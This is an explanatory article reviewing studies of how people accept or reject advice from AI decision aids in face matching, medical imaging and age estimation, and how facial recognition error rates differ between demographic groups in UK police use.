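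Experienced people may also rely less on an AI without being better at spotting its errors. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted). Reliance averaged about 0.5 and fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under five years to over 15. This gives experienced people modest protection when the AI is wrong, but they also benefit modestly less when it is right. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer), showed that loss more clearly. Experts were less likely than non-experts to correct a mistake after the AI made a correct suggestion, and more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI had just supported.

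## Rejecting answers that are right

Like the endoscopy experts, many people reject correct answers from an AI. This is easiest to see in face matching, where the best systems are far more accurate than most people.

### Help from a better face matcher

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five experiments in which people judged pairs of photographs with the help of answers from a simulated face recognition system. The researchers told participants exactly how accurate the system was. When the system was right more than about 90% of the time, most participants improved with its help, but on average they stayed well below the system's own accuracy.

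In two of these experiments, participants averaged 85% correct with a system that was right on 82 of 84 pairs. They therefore made an average of 12 or 13 errors each. At most two of those could come from accepting the system's errors, so the average participant must have rejected at least ten right answers.

Two changes that might have helped made no detectable difference. In one experiment, participants saw the similarity score as well as the answer. In another, the researchers placed the system's errors on pairs that people found either hard or easy, and errors on the easy pairs should have been simple to catch. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, by Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, later compared the results with statistical models of how a person and a machine might work together. Participants performed about as well as some of the least efficient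 models predict.

### A system that was right every time

Participants in those experiments knew that the system made mistakes, so they had a reason to look for them. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) largely removed that reason by using a real system, adding no errors, and telling participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs.

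The test had 160 pairs of men's faces, with a mix of ethnicities similar to London's. Only 16 pairs showed different people, because impostors are rare at real checks. Participants, who all lived in London, rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then saw the system's output and rated the pair again. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, rescaled so that anything above 0.5 meant a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The system was right on all 160 pairs, so anyone who copied it would have scored 100%, but no participant did.

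One possible reason is that the system's scores differ from people's judgements of which faces look alike. When 111 other people rated how similar the faces in each pair were, their average ratings correlated only moderately with the system's scores (0.54 for same-person pairs and 0.43 for different-person pairs), although the raters agreed closely with one another. If two photographs of the same person look clearly different to almost everyone, "match" can seem like an obvious mistake.

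Participants who saw the score were no more accurate than those who saw only the bare answer, but they leaned less towards "same person", a tendency that makes it easier for an impostor to get through. The bare-answer group leaned further that way within the first 40 pairs, even in the ratings they gave before seeing the system's answer, probably because they were learning that nearly every pair matched. Participants who saw the score also changed their confidence ratings less when it was close to the threshold, whereas those who saw the bare answer changed theirs by about the same amount on borderline pairs as on clear ones.

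Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend always showing the score. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two groups took part in separate experiments, and the 111 people who never saw the system's output leaned towards "same person" about as much as the group shown only its answer. The score may have reduced a bias that people have anyway when impostors are rare. Being cautious about borderline pairs didn't help in this test, because the system was right about those too, but it would be sensible with a system that tends to make its errors on such pairs. Scores can also mislead people. In an experiment by Stewart and Kukucka (2025), reported in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people thought a face looked more like the suspect's when it came with a high confidence score, even though the researchers had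 assigned the scores at random.

### Trust, skill and self-confidence

Some people use a face recognition system much better than others. Carragher and colleagues had 160 Americans match 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 more with a system that was right 95% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%. Their figures imply that the average participant accepted about 0.9 of the system's two wrong answers and rejected about 2.6 of its 38 right ones. The same people relied on the system both too much and too little within a few minutes, and relying on it too little caused nearly three times as many errors.

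Before using the system, 130 participants said they trusted it to help them and 30 said they did not. Those who trusted it improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the others, but they also caught fewer of its errors. The system got two pairs wrong. Trusting participants judged an average of 1.55 of these correctly when working alone and 1.06 when they saw the system's answers. For the others, the average fell less, from 1.57 to 1.33. When a system is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, the benefit of accepting more right answers outweighs the harm of missing a few more errors.

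However, Mueller and colleagues found no relationship between trust in AI and how far people followed the system. They asked about the use of AI in general, whereas Carragher and colleagues asked about the particular system participants were about to use. An employer who wants to know whether a border officer will follow a passport gate would probably learn more by asking the officer about the gate than about AI in general.

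Overconfidence does not easily explain why people overruled the system. After working alone, participants in the study by Carragher and colleagues estimated their own accuracy at 64% on average, much lower than it was, and the system's at 88%. If their errors and the system's were independent, then by these estimates the system would be right in about 80% of disagreements. Participants also predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help, and only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the system would alone.

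Carragher and colleagues suggest that participants may have neglected the stated probability when judging each pair. A figure like 95% is abstract, while two faces that look different make an immediate impression. Such neglect would explain how someone can believe the system is better than they are and still overrule it whenever they strongly disagree.

Fifteen participants scored 100% with the system's help. Participants who at least equalled the system's 95% had been more accurate on their own than the rest (85.7% compared with 79.2%). People who trusted the system more also tended to score higher with its help. Mueller and colleagues likewise found that people who were better at matching faces alone eliminated a larger share of their errors when they had help. So the people who most need a system's help may be the least able to use it well.

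People can also get the same accuracy score by using the system in different ways. Eight participants scored 95% by accepting all its answers. Another eight scored 95% by catching both of its errors but overturning two right answers. From the scores alone, a manager could not tell those who weren't checking from those who checked well but overruled the system too often.

### Doctors who reject a good diagnosis

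Clinicians also overrule AIs that are more accurate than they are, though in one recent study they usually deferred to the AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums as showing chronic infection with a hole in the eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same photographs again with an AI's answers, 95% of which were right. Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 89.7% among professors, from 65.0% to 93.8% among senior residents and from 54.4% to 86.6% among junior residents.

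The clinicians' first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were right. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 31.7% of those diagnoses were right.

The gap between 95.9% and 31.7% does not show how much harm the rejections did, because the AI itself was more often wrong in the cases that clinicians rejected. To measure the harm, we need to know how often accepting would have been right in those 104 cases. The study's totals imply that the answer is between 64 and 69, about twice as often as the clinicians were right. The last column of this table gives the corresponding range for each group:

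| Group | Accepted the AI's answer | Right after accepting | Right after rejecting | Rejected answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 50 of 76 | 48 of 50 | 11 of 26 | 12 to 15 |
| Senior residents | 157 of 187 | 152 of 157 | 14 of 30 | 9 to 16 |
| Junior residents | 188 of 236 | 179 of 188 | 8 of 48 | 30 to 40 |

Nearly all the harm came from the junior residents. Professors and senior residents were right about as often after rejecting the AI's answer as they would have been after accepting it. Junior residents rejected a smaller share of answers than professors did, but they were worse at choosing which ones to reject.

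In disagreements with the AI, the clinicians as a whole rejected about 70% of its wrong answers and only about 15% of its right ones, so they were nearly five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. But the AI was right at least about eight times as often as it was wrong in those disagreements, so overruling it would have improved their results only if that ratio had been above about eight. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have given at least 443 right diagnoses out of 499, compared with the clinicians' 412.

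Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. In 33 readings, a clinician first gave the same right answer as the AI, then gave a wrong one three months later. Yi and colleagues also used only photographs on which two specialists had agreed, which probably left out many of the hardest cases.

### An accurate AI that did not help on average

The trainees in the ear study improved by around 30 percentage points. The 227 radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues did not improve on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

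Radiologists in the study saw chest X-rays alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's estimates of how likely various conditions were, or with both. This let the researchers measure the effects of the history and the AI separately. For each condition, the radiologists estimated its probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or further tests. Beforehand, they had learned how the AI worked and how it had performed in tests, and had seen its output for 50 example patients. Some radiologists read the same X-rays both with and without the AI, which showed how its output changed their estimates.

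Chest X-rays rarely come with a definitive test result, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer. They counted that answer as 0 if the condition was absent and 1 if it was present, and measured error as the distance between it and the probability a radiologist gave. A radiologist who gave a 30% probability for a condition that was absent had an error of 0.3.

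Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's estimates moved their own estimates 18% closer to the AI's, so they were paying attention to it, but their average error did not reliably fall. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's estimate was close to zero, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped them when they had been unsure, but made them less accurate when they had been confident that a condition was absent. Someone who combined the evidence ideally would not get worse on average in any of these situations.

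### How the same radiologist errs in both directions

Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists revised their estimates:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × log strength of the AI's evidence + d × log odds from one's own reading

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the condition is present than if it is absent. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, *b* and *d* are both 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87, and the strength of the evidence was calculated without regard to what the radiologist had already seen. The model thus includes both mistakes described earlier: giving the AI too little weight and counting shared evidence twice.

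Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the AI's output, taken by itself, is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it. Leaving out the model's constant term, the radiologist's new estimate is:

0.26 × ln 4 + 0.87 × ln 0.25 ≈ −0.85, which is a probability of about 30%

The same response from the radiologist can be under-reliance or over-reliance, depending on what the AI detected. If the AI detected something entirely new, the right answer is 50%, and the radiologist under-relied on it. If the AI only responded to a shadow the radiologist had already taken into account, the right answer is still 20%, and the radiologist over-relied on it.

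Sometimes an AI estimate that suggests pneumonia by itself should make the radiologist think pneumonia is less likely. An estimate of 30% may be higher than the AI gives for most patients, so by itself it is evidence of pneumonia. But a radiologist who has seen a suspicious shadow might have expected a higher estimate if it were pneumonia, and should then become less worried. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' estimates on average, whereas ideal reasoning would have lowered them.

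The researchers sorted readings by how the AI's evidence, taken by itself, compared with what it really added to the radiologist's own reading. Negative numbers mean that error fell:

| The AI's evidence, taken by itself | Share of readings | Change in error, ideal reasoning | Change in error, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points the right way, but no more strongly than it should | 24.7% | −0.238 | −0.111 |
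| Points the right way, but too strongly | 53.8% | −0.009 | +0.033 |
| Points the wrong way | 21.5% | −0.083 | +0.043 |

In the top row, radiologists got less than half of the available improvement. In the other two rows, the AI made their readings worse. Multiplying each change in error by its share of readings gives −0.027, +0.018 and +0.009, which add up to zero. The AI had large effects, but they cancelled out in the average. Ideal reasoning would have reduced the error by about 0.08 on average, roughly a third of the average error of 0.22.

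### Large changes of belief that leave the answer the same

This model may not describe people who see only a plain answer. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans looked at photographs of 160 people and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's answer, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate.

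The AI was right 76.3% of the time. A participant's estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. By that measure, participants were right 61.8% of the time before seeing the AI's answer and 66.2% afterwards. They left 78.6% of their estimates unchanged. About half of the participants had learned how accurate the AI was, but their final estimates were no more accurate than the others'.

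Much of this inertia was reasonable, because participants who already agreed with the AI had little reason to move. But when participants had put the chance that a person was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI's answer was "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. If the AI's answer were independent evidence, Bayes' rule would have moved someone who really was that sure to only about 7%. An estimate of 31.8% still favours "under 21", so an AI can greatly weaken people's confidence without changing their answer. Participants who disagreed with the AI but had been close to 50% moved by only about 8 percentage points.

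Agarwal and colleagues' model predicts the opposite pattern, with the smallest changes among the people who are most certain. Kovach and colleagues found that a simpler rule fitted better. On this rule, people keep their estimate if it already agrees with the AI's answer, and otherwise move part of the way to 50%:

new estimate = 0.44 × old estimate + 0.56 × 50%

For an old estimate of 2.5%, this gives about 29%, close to what participants did. A more flexible version of this rule fit about two-thirds of participants, and a model like the one for radiologists fit the rest. The averages combine people who ignored the AI's answer with people who adopted it.

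Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data. When the AI's estimate was above 66% or below 33%, the radiologists also seemed to change their estimates more if it contradicted a firm opinion than if they had been unsure. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because it is harder to tell whether the AI contradicts a radiologist when it gives a probability. If the pattern is real, the low weight of 0.26 is an average over very different reactions. The pattern would also help to explain why the AI did harm when radiologists were confident that a condition was absent, because it may have moved them away from correct estimates.

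### When to show the AI at all

If radiologists combined evidence ideally, a hospital would always do at least as well by showing them the AI's output, apart from the cost of their time. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what it should do given how radiologists really behave. For each X-ray, the hospital could let the AI decide, ask a radiologist who cannot see the AI's output, or ask one who can. The best choice has the lowest total cost:

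total cost = cost of a missed case × expected loss from errors + cost of the radiologist's time

The expected loss also counts false alarms, giving each about half the weight of a missed case. The radiologists' own decisions implied this weighting. A radiologist's reading cost about $10.

The best policy rarely showed radiologists the AI's output. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its output helped radiologists, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, but seeing its output made them less accurate. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if missing one costs less than $100. At much higher costs, radiologists should decide about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's output. If they combined the evidence correctly, they should see it in many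 more cases.

The researchers calculated this from past readings and did not test the policy in a trial. Radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were getting only those that were difficult for the AI. The researchers also considered one condition at a time, but the AI can be confident about one condition and uncertain about another on the same X-ray. The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to the AI, because the specialists who set the right answers had seen the patients' histories and the AI had not.

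Instead of having the AI's output hidden from them, radiologists might learn to use it better through training or experience, though the experiment did not test this. Telling them to trust the AI more would not be enough, because they would also give more weight to evidence they had already counted.

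## How difficulty, time pressure and changing accuracy alter acceptance

People should rely more on an AI when an image is hard, if the AI is accurate. Suppose a face recognition system is right about 95% of pairs and its user is right about 71%. When they disagree, the system is right about 89% of the time. If harder pairs lower the user's accuracy to 58% but don't affect the system's, that figure rises to 93%. But a system that is right only 5% of the time is right in fewer than 5% of disagreements, whether the pairs are easy or hard. The system's accuracy therefore matters far more than the difficulty of the pair, and what an unsure user most needs to know is how accurate the system is.

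### Good and bad machines on easier and harder faces

In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) asked 320 people, recruited online in five European countries, to judge whether each of 30 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants answered "no", "probably not", "probably yes" or "yes". Most then saw a machine's answer and similarity score, and could change their own answer. Half the participants judged the pairs that people in a preliminary study had been least sure about. The other half judged somewhat easier pairs, but people without a machine were still right only 67% of the time on these.

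The researchers made bad machines by reversing a real system's scores, so that 0.9 became 0.1. A wrong answer therefore came with as extreme a score as a right one, and the score gave no warning. Each row of this table describes 20 people:

| Pairs | Machine's accuracy | People's accuracy before its answer | People's accuracy after | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 95% | 71% | 80% | 0.01 |
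| Easier | 50% | 69% | 66% | 0.05 |
| Easier | 5% | 64% | 61% | −0.03 |
| Harder | 95% | 58% | 65% | 0.13 |
| Harder | 50% | 55% | 56% | 0.24 |
| Harder | 5% | 54% | 38% | 0.21 |

The influence column is an average of a measure much like the weight of advice. It codes the four answers as −2, −1, 1 and 2, and puts the machine's score on the same scale:

influence = (second answer − first answer) / (machine − first answer), if the machine and the first answer are at least 1 apart

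influence = −|second answer − first answer|, if they are closer

The second line can be misleading. Someone who answers "probably yes", sees that the machine agrees and changes to "yes" is given an influence score of −1, although the machine has probably made them surer. This helps explain how the good machine could raise accuracy by 9 points on the easier pairs even though its average influence was almost zero.

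The changes in accuracy are easier to interpret. If people's errors were spread evenly over the pairs, then on easier pairs participants with the good machine corrected, on balance, about a third of the mistakes it could have helped them with, while those with the bad machine gave up about 5% of the right answers it contradicted. On harder pairs, participants corrected about 18% of such mistakes with the good machine and gave up about 31% of such right answers with the bad one. Groups of 20 are too small to show that people follow a bad machine more readily than a good one, but these participants showed no sign of telling the two apart on harder pairs.

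After the task, participants rated how useful the machine had been, for example in helping them when they were unsure. They rated more accurate machines as more useful on easier pairs, but rated more and less accurate machines about equally on harder ones.

The results provide little evidence about catching impostors, because 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person. In most of its errors, the bad machine therefore labelled two photographs of one person as different people.

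### Why hard pairs hide a bad machine

Participants never learned the right answers, so they could judge the machine only by how often it agreed with them. If a person is right in a share *h* of cases and the machine in a share *a*, and their errors are independent, then:

chance that they agree = a × h + (1 − a)(1 − h)

On the easier pairs, participants would be expected to agree with the good machine about 21 times out of 30 and with the bad one about 11 times, a noticeable difference. On the harder pairs, the expected numbers are 17 and 14, and a participant could easily attribute such a small gap to luck. Someone who is right only half the time will agree with any machine half the time, regardless of its accuracy.

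An earlier experiment with faces seemed to show that people can detect a bad AI without learning the right answers. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) asked people whether faces were real or computer-generated. Without help, people were right about 56% of the time. A group of 50 scored 63.2% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, and another group of 50 scored 56.6% with an AI that was right only 10% of the time.

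Participants agreed with the good AI 62.8% of the time and with the bad one 47.6% of the time. By the formula above, someone who was right 56% of the time and ignored both AIs would agree with the good one about 55% of the time and the bad one about 45%, so most of the gap would have appeared even if nobody had noticed anything about either AI. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Boyd and colleagues' conclusion that people sense how accurate an AI is. The clearer result is that the bad AI did little harm, whereas the bad machine cut accuracy on hard face pairs by 16 points.

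The images may explain part of the difference. Four of the 18 faces that each participant judged with an AI came from generators whose faces people recognised as fake at least 90% of the time. An AI that labels such a face "real" is obviously wrong, which gives people a reason to doubt its other answers. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues chose their harder pairs because people were unsure about them, so few of the machine's errors could have been obvious.

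The procedure probably mattered too. Boyd and colleagues made participants spend at least ten seconds on each face and draw around the parts that had led to their decision, so everyone had to find reasons of their own. The face-matching participants only had to decide whether to change an answer. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation matters more.

### When a mask hides part of the face

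*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier Maryland experiment on labelled face pairs with 150 new volunteers. For some volunteers, a digital mask covered the lower part of one face in each pair, which made the faces harder to compare without changing the label beside them. The labels were again right only half the time.

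Masks lowered accuracy from about 80% to about 67%. They also more than doubled the effect of the labels on the criterion, which is how much evidence people require for a match. Without masks, the criterion was 0.21 higher when the label was "different people" than when it was "same person". With masks, the difference was 0.45.

Weaker evidence would justify most of this increase. The ideal shift is inversely proportional to d′ (the ability to tell the pairs apart), which masks reduced from about 1.7 to about 0.9. Someone who thought the labels equally reliable with and without masks should therefore have increased their shift from 0.21 to about 0.38. More worryingly, the volunteers' confidence averaged 1.88 on a scale from 0 to 3 both with and without masks, so they apparently didn't notice they were making more mistakes and depending more on the labels.

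In a second study of 497 people, Barragan and colleagues told those who saw masked faces that the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. The shift was then only 0.16 in the 65% group and 0.25 in the 95% group. The researchers concluded that making people aware of errors reduces the bias, but only the 65% group had a reliably smaller shift than the earlier group that saw masked faces and was given no accuracy figure.

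A smaller shift is also not always better. Someone who believed the 95% figure should have shifted by almost 6, which means following nearly every label. Participants' later estimates of the algorithm's accuracy generally matched the figure they had been told, so they seem to have believed it without using it. This protected them here because the labels were actually no better than guesses, but it would waste most of the help from a system that is right 95% of the time.

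*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports three experiments, using questions that didn't involve faces, in which people also relied more on an algorithm's advice as the questions became harder. This increase was larger than for advice from a crowd.

### Less time to look

A short look makes a face pair harder without changing the photographs. Hua and colleagues varied how long participants could look at each pair, but not how long they could take to answer. The system was equally accurate at every viewing time. The first answers and the last column are calculated from the researchers' averages, and the last column also assumes independent errors:

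| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Answers changed | Share of disagreements in which people switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | about 45% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | about 46% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | about 42% |

With the system's help, the gap in accuracy between the shortest and longest viewing times shrank from nearly 5 points to about 2. Participants changed more answers under time pressure, mainly because they made more mistakes and so disagreed with the system more often. When they did disagree, they were only slightly more willing to switch than when they had more time.

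Confidence had a much larger effect:

| Confidence in first answer | Switched, system right | Switched, system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15.4% |
| Definitely | 6.7% | 6.7% |

These percentages include answers that already agreed with the system, so they understate how willing people were to switch. Judging from the totals, when the system was right and contradicted them, participants switched in roughly 70% of cases where they had guessed, 45% where they had answered "probably" and just over a quarter where they had answered "definitely".

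People sensibly conformed more when they were less sure, but they were poor at detecting when the system was wrong. When they disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer about 49% of the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong.

Time pressure might still make people accept more of a system's errors. On the pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its starting value in the two-second condition, 45% in the five-second condition and 31% in the ten-second condition. The researchers found no reliable difference between these drops. But the system made only two errors in each condition, and participants were initially right on fewer than half of those pairs, so the average participant had less than one right answer per condition to give up. A better test would need many more pairs, because adding errors to the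 same 78 would make the system unrealistically inaccurate. In an earlier experiment by Hua and colleagues with an easier set of faces, the results followed the expected pattern but were not statistically significant.

Experts may also lean more on an AI when they are short of time. In Rosbach and colleagues' study of tumour cells, pathology staff made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. The average weight they gave to the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. They abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one 19 times out of 280 in both conditions. In those cases, their estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 percentage points off, compared with 19.4), but with so few cases, chance could explain the difference.

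Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. They also note that a pathologist's time pressure usually comes from a heavy caseload, which a countdown may not reproduce. Similarly, a border officer with a long queue can look at a difficult pair of faces again, but has to keep working quickly for hours.

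### A machine that gets worse

A system's accuracy can change after an update or when the images it receives change. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues simulated this with a machine that was right 95% of the time for the first ten pairs, 50% for the next ten and 5% for the last ten. Another machine improved from 5% to 50% to 95%. Some participants were told in a notice before each group of ten that the next suggestions would come from machine A, B or C, but not whether the new machine was better or worse.

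On the easier pairs, among participants who had the deteriorating machine and no notice, accuracy fell from 71% to 67% after they saw its answers. They moved towards its answer on 22% of pairs. Among those given the notice, accuracy went from 70% to 69%, and they moved towards the machine's answer on 11% of pairs. The researchers suggest that the machine's early success led people to keep relying on it after it had become less accurate, and that a simple notice prevented this.

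The evidence that the notice helped is weak. Lost accuracy differed by 3 percentage points, or about one pair in 30 per person, between groups of 20 people. An AI that was right half the time throughout, with errors at random, also lowered people's accuracy by 3 points. Participants in the notice group also knew from the start that they would use three AIs, so they may have been more cautious even before the first change.

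On harder pairs, neither of the machines that changed altered accuracy by more than about a point, with or without the notice. People who can't tell that a machine is good at first have little reason to begin trusting it. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) likewise reports that first impressions of a system mattered only to users who knew the subject. Of 28 experienced users whose system made its errors late, 21 said their trust began high and then fell. When the errors came early, trust began low and rose only slightly.

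Announcing an update can also restore trust that isn't warranted. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes earlier findings that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that just mentioning an update can help restore trust after failures. A hospital that tells its radiologists about an update should also tell them how the error rates changed.

General warnings may not help either. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images with advice that became less accurate for a while and then recovered. The images were geometric shapes or pictures that could be real or fake. Telling participants to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice made them perform worse. Such a general instruction gives people a reason to doubt correct advice as well as wrong advice. Participants also reported more trust and less distrust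 after the decline in accuracy, whichever instructions they had received.

### Learning from the right answers

People can learn that a source is unreliable if they find out the right answer after each decision. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about subjects such as physics and probability. In one experiment, 420 students received advice on five questions. Some had a conversation with a chatbot, while others saw a single line stating the supposedly correct answer, much like an image classifier's label. The first four pieces of advice were either all right or all wrong. The fifth was always wrong and concerned the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

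| Advice | Students learned the right answers | Accepted the last answer after four right ones | Accepted it after four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One line | No | 19% | 16% |
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers became much less likely to follow a source that had always been wrong. When students didn't learn the answers, the source's record made no reliable difference to whether they followed it. Kovach and colleagues also gave no feedback to their participants, who judged ages from photographs, and saw no overall change in how people used the AI during the experiment.

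When people are very unsure, even feedback may not stop them from following a wrong AI. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last question was one that students had little confidence about. They had just learned that the chatbot had been wrong four times in a row, yet it still persuaded 61% of them to change their answer. Similarly, people judging the harder face pairs followed a machine that was almost always wrong, although they received no feedback.

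Learning the outcomes of earlier cases can also make people trust an AI more. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that participants who saw the outcomes generally gave the AI more weight on the next case, but less if its advice had just made them less accurate. Participants who didn't see the outcomes showed neither pattern.

In medicine, an AI's answer can affect which outcomes people see. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients "highly sensitive" to the drug and half "lowly sensitive". The labels did not predict recovery, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered under either label. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

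Participants treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at an average of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' own choices made the labels seem correct. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, because more of them got the drug. To find the error, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients under each label, but the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Breast screening has a similar gap in its feedback. A woman who is recalled has further tests, which show whether the AI's flag was right. If neither the AI nor the radiologist flags her, a missed cancer may not be found until she has symptoms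 or attends her next screening.

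## When the AI is less accurate for some groups

An AI may work well on light skin but poorly on dark skin, or well on men's faces but poorly on women's. Its overall accuracy will still be high if most of the people in a test belong to groups it handles well. A user who knows only the overall figure will then rely on the AI too much for the groups it handles worst.

Suppose a face recognition system is right about 98% of pairs from group A and 70% of pairs from group B, and that nine in ten pairs come from group A. A reviewer working alone is right about 80% of pairs from either group, and the two make independent errors:

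| | All pairs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| System right | 95% | 98% | 70% |
| System right when it disagrees with the reviewer | 83% | 92% | 37% |

A reviewer who knows only that the system is 95% accurate should side with it in every disagreement. For group B, doing so lowers the reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 70%. This loss would not show in the overall results, because accuracy across all pairs would rise from 80% to 95%. Group B makes up a tenth of the pairs, but more than 60% of those in which deferring replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

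### False matches in police searches

A single accuracy figure can also hide a gap between groups if it measures only one kind of error. The Home Office gives the British police database software a success rate of over 99%, but this covers only searches for people who are in the database. For people who are not in it, the relevant figure is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches that return a wrong candidate.

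When the National Physical Laboratory tested the software, this rate varied enormously at a lower threshold. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* gives the first three figures below, and The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) gives the last two:

| Person in the photograph | Searches that returned a wrong candidate |
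|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The false match rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men, so even the figure for Black people as a whole is misleading. The threshold was the same for everyone, but photographs of two different Black women were more likely to get a similarity score above it. When police chiefs abandoned their stricter threshold, they went back to one that produced a larger gap between groups.

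These rates affect how much an officer should trust a candidate the software returns. Suppose the right person is in the database in half of all searches, and the software finds them 99% of the time when they are, regardless of group. Among searches that return a candidate, the right person would be missing from the results in about one in 2,500 for white people and one in 11 for Black women. An officer who had mostly searched for white suspects would have good reason to trust the software, and so could trust it too much when the suspect was a Black woman.

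Some officers seem to trust the software too much. The police inspectorate examined these searches in 2026. It found that some officers had treated the scores as entirely accurate, according to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) reports that the inspectors could not be certain whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

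The Home Office's facial recognition software is also old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes its maker as saying that later versions are much less biased. The article also reports higher error rates for older people, whereas Liberty Investigates describes the system as biased against young people.

Newer systems have done better in official tests. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on Idemia's planned replacement reports that the system has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups, so police will still have to choose one of those settings. The government plans to make the replacement available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

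The National Physical Laboratory also tested a Corsight system that compares passers-by with a watchlist. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, with a watchlist of 18,000 images, the false positive rate was about one in 5,700 and differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant. When false positives are this rare, though, only a very large test can show whether they are more common in one group. The system recognised 94% of the Black men on the watchlist and 86% of the white men.

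*Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, an article by researchers published in The Conversation in February 2026, argues that the systems now used in Britain and the United States are no longer less accurate for non-white faces. It also cites NIST tests in which the 16 leading algorithms missed fewer than 1% of matches with false positives held at 0.3%. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether accuracy differs between groups. The claim may be true of the best algorithms, but British police were still using the older algorithm in November 2026.

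### When the reviewer has the same weakness

People are generally better at telling apart faces of their own race than faces of another, which psychologists call the other-race effect. The usual explanation is practice. Someone who grows up among mostly white faces, for example, learns which features distinguish white people from one another, and those features may be less useful for telling apart people of other races.

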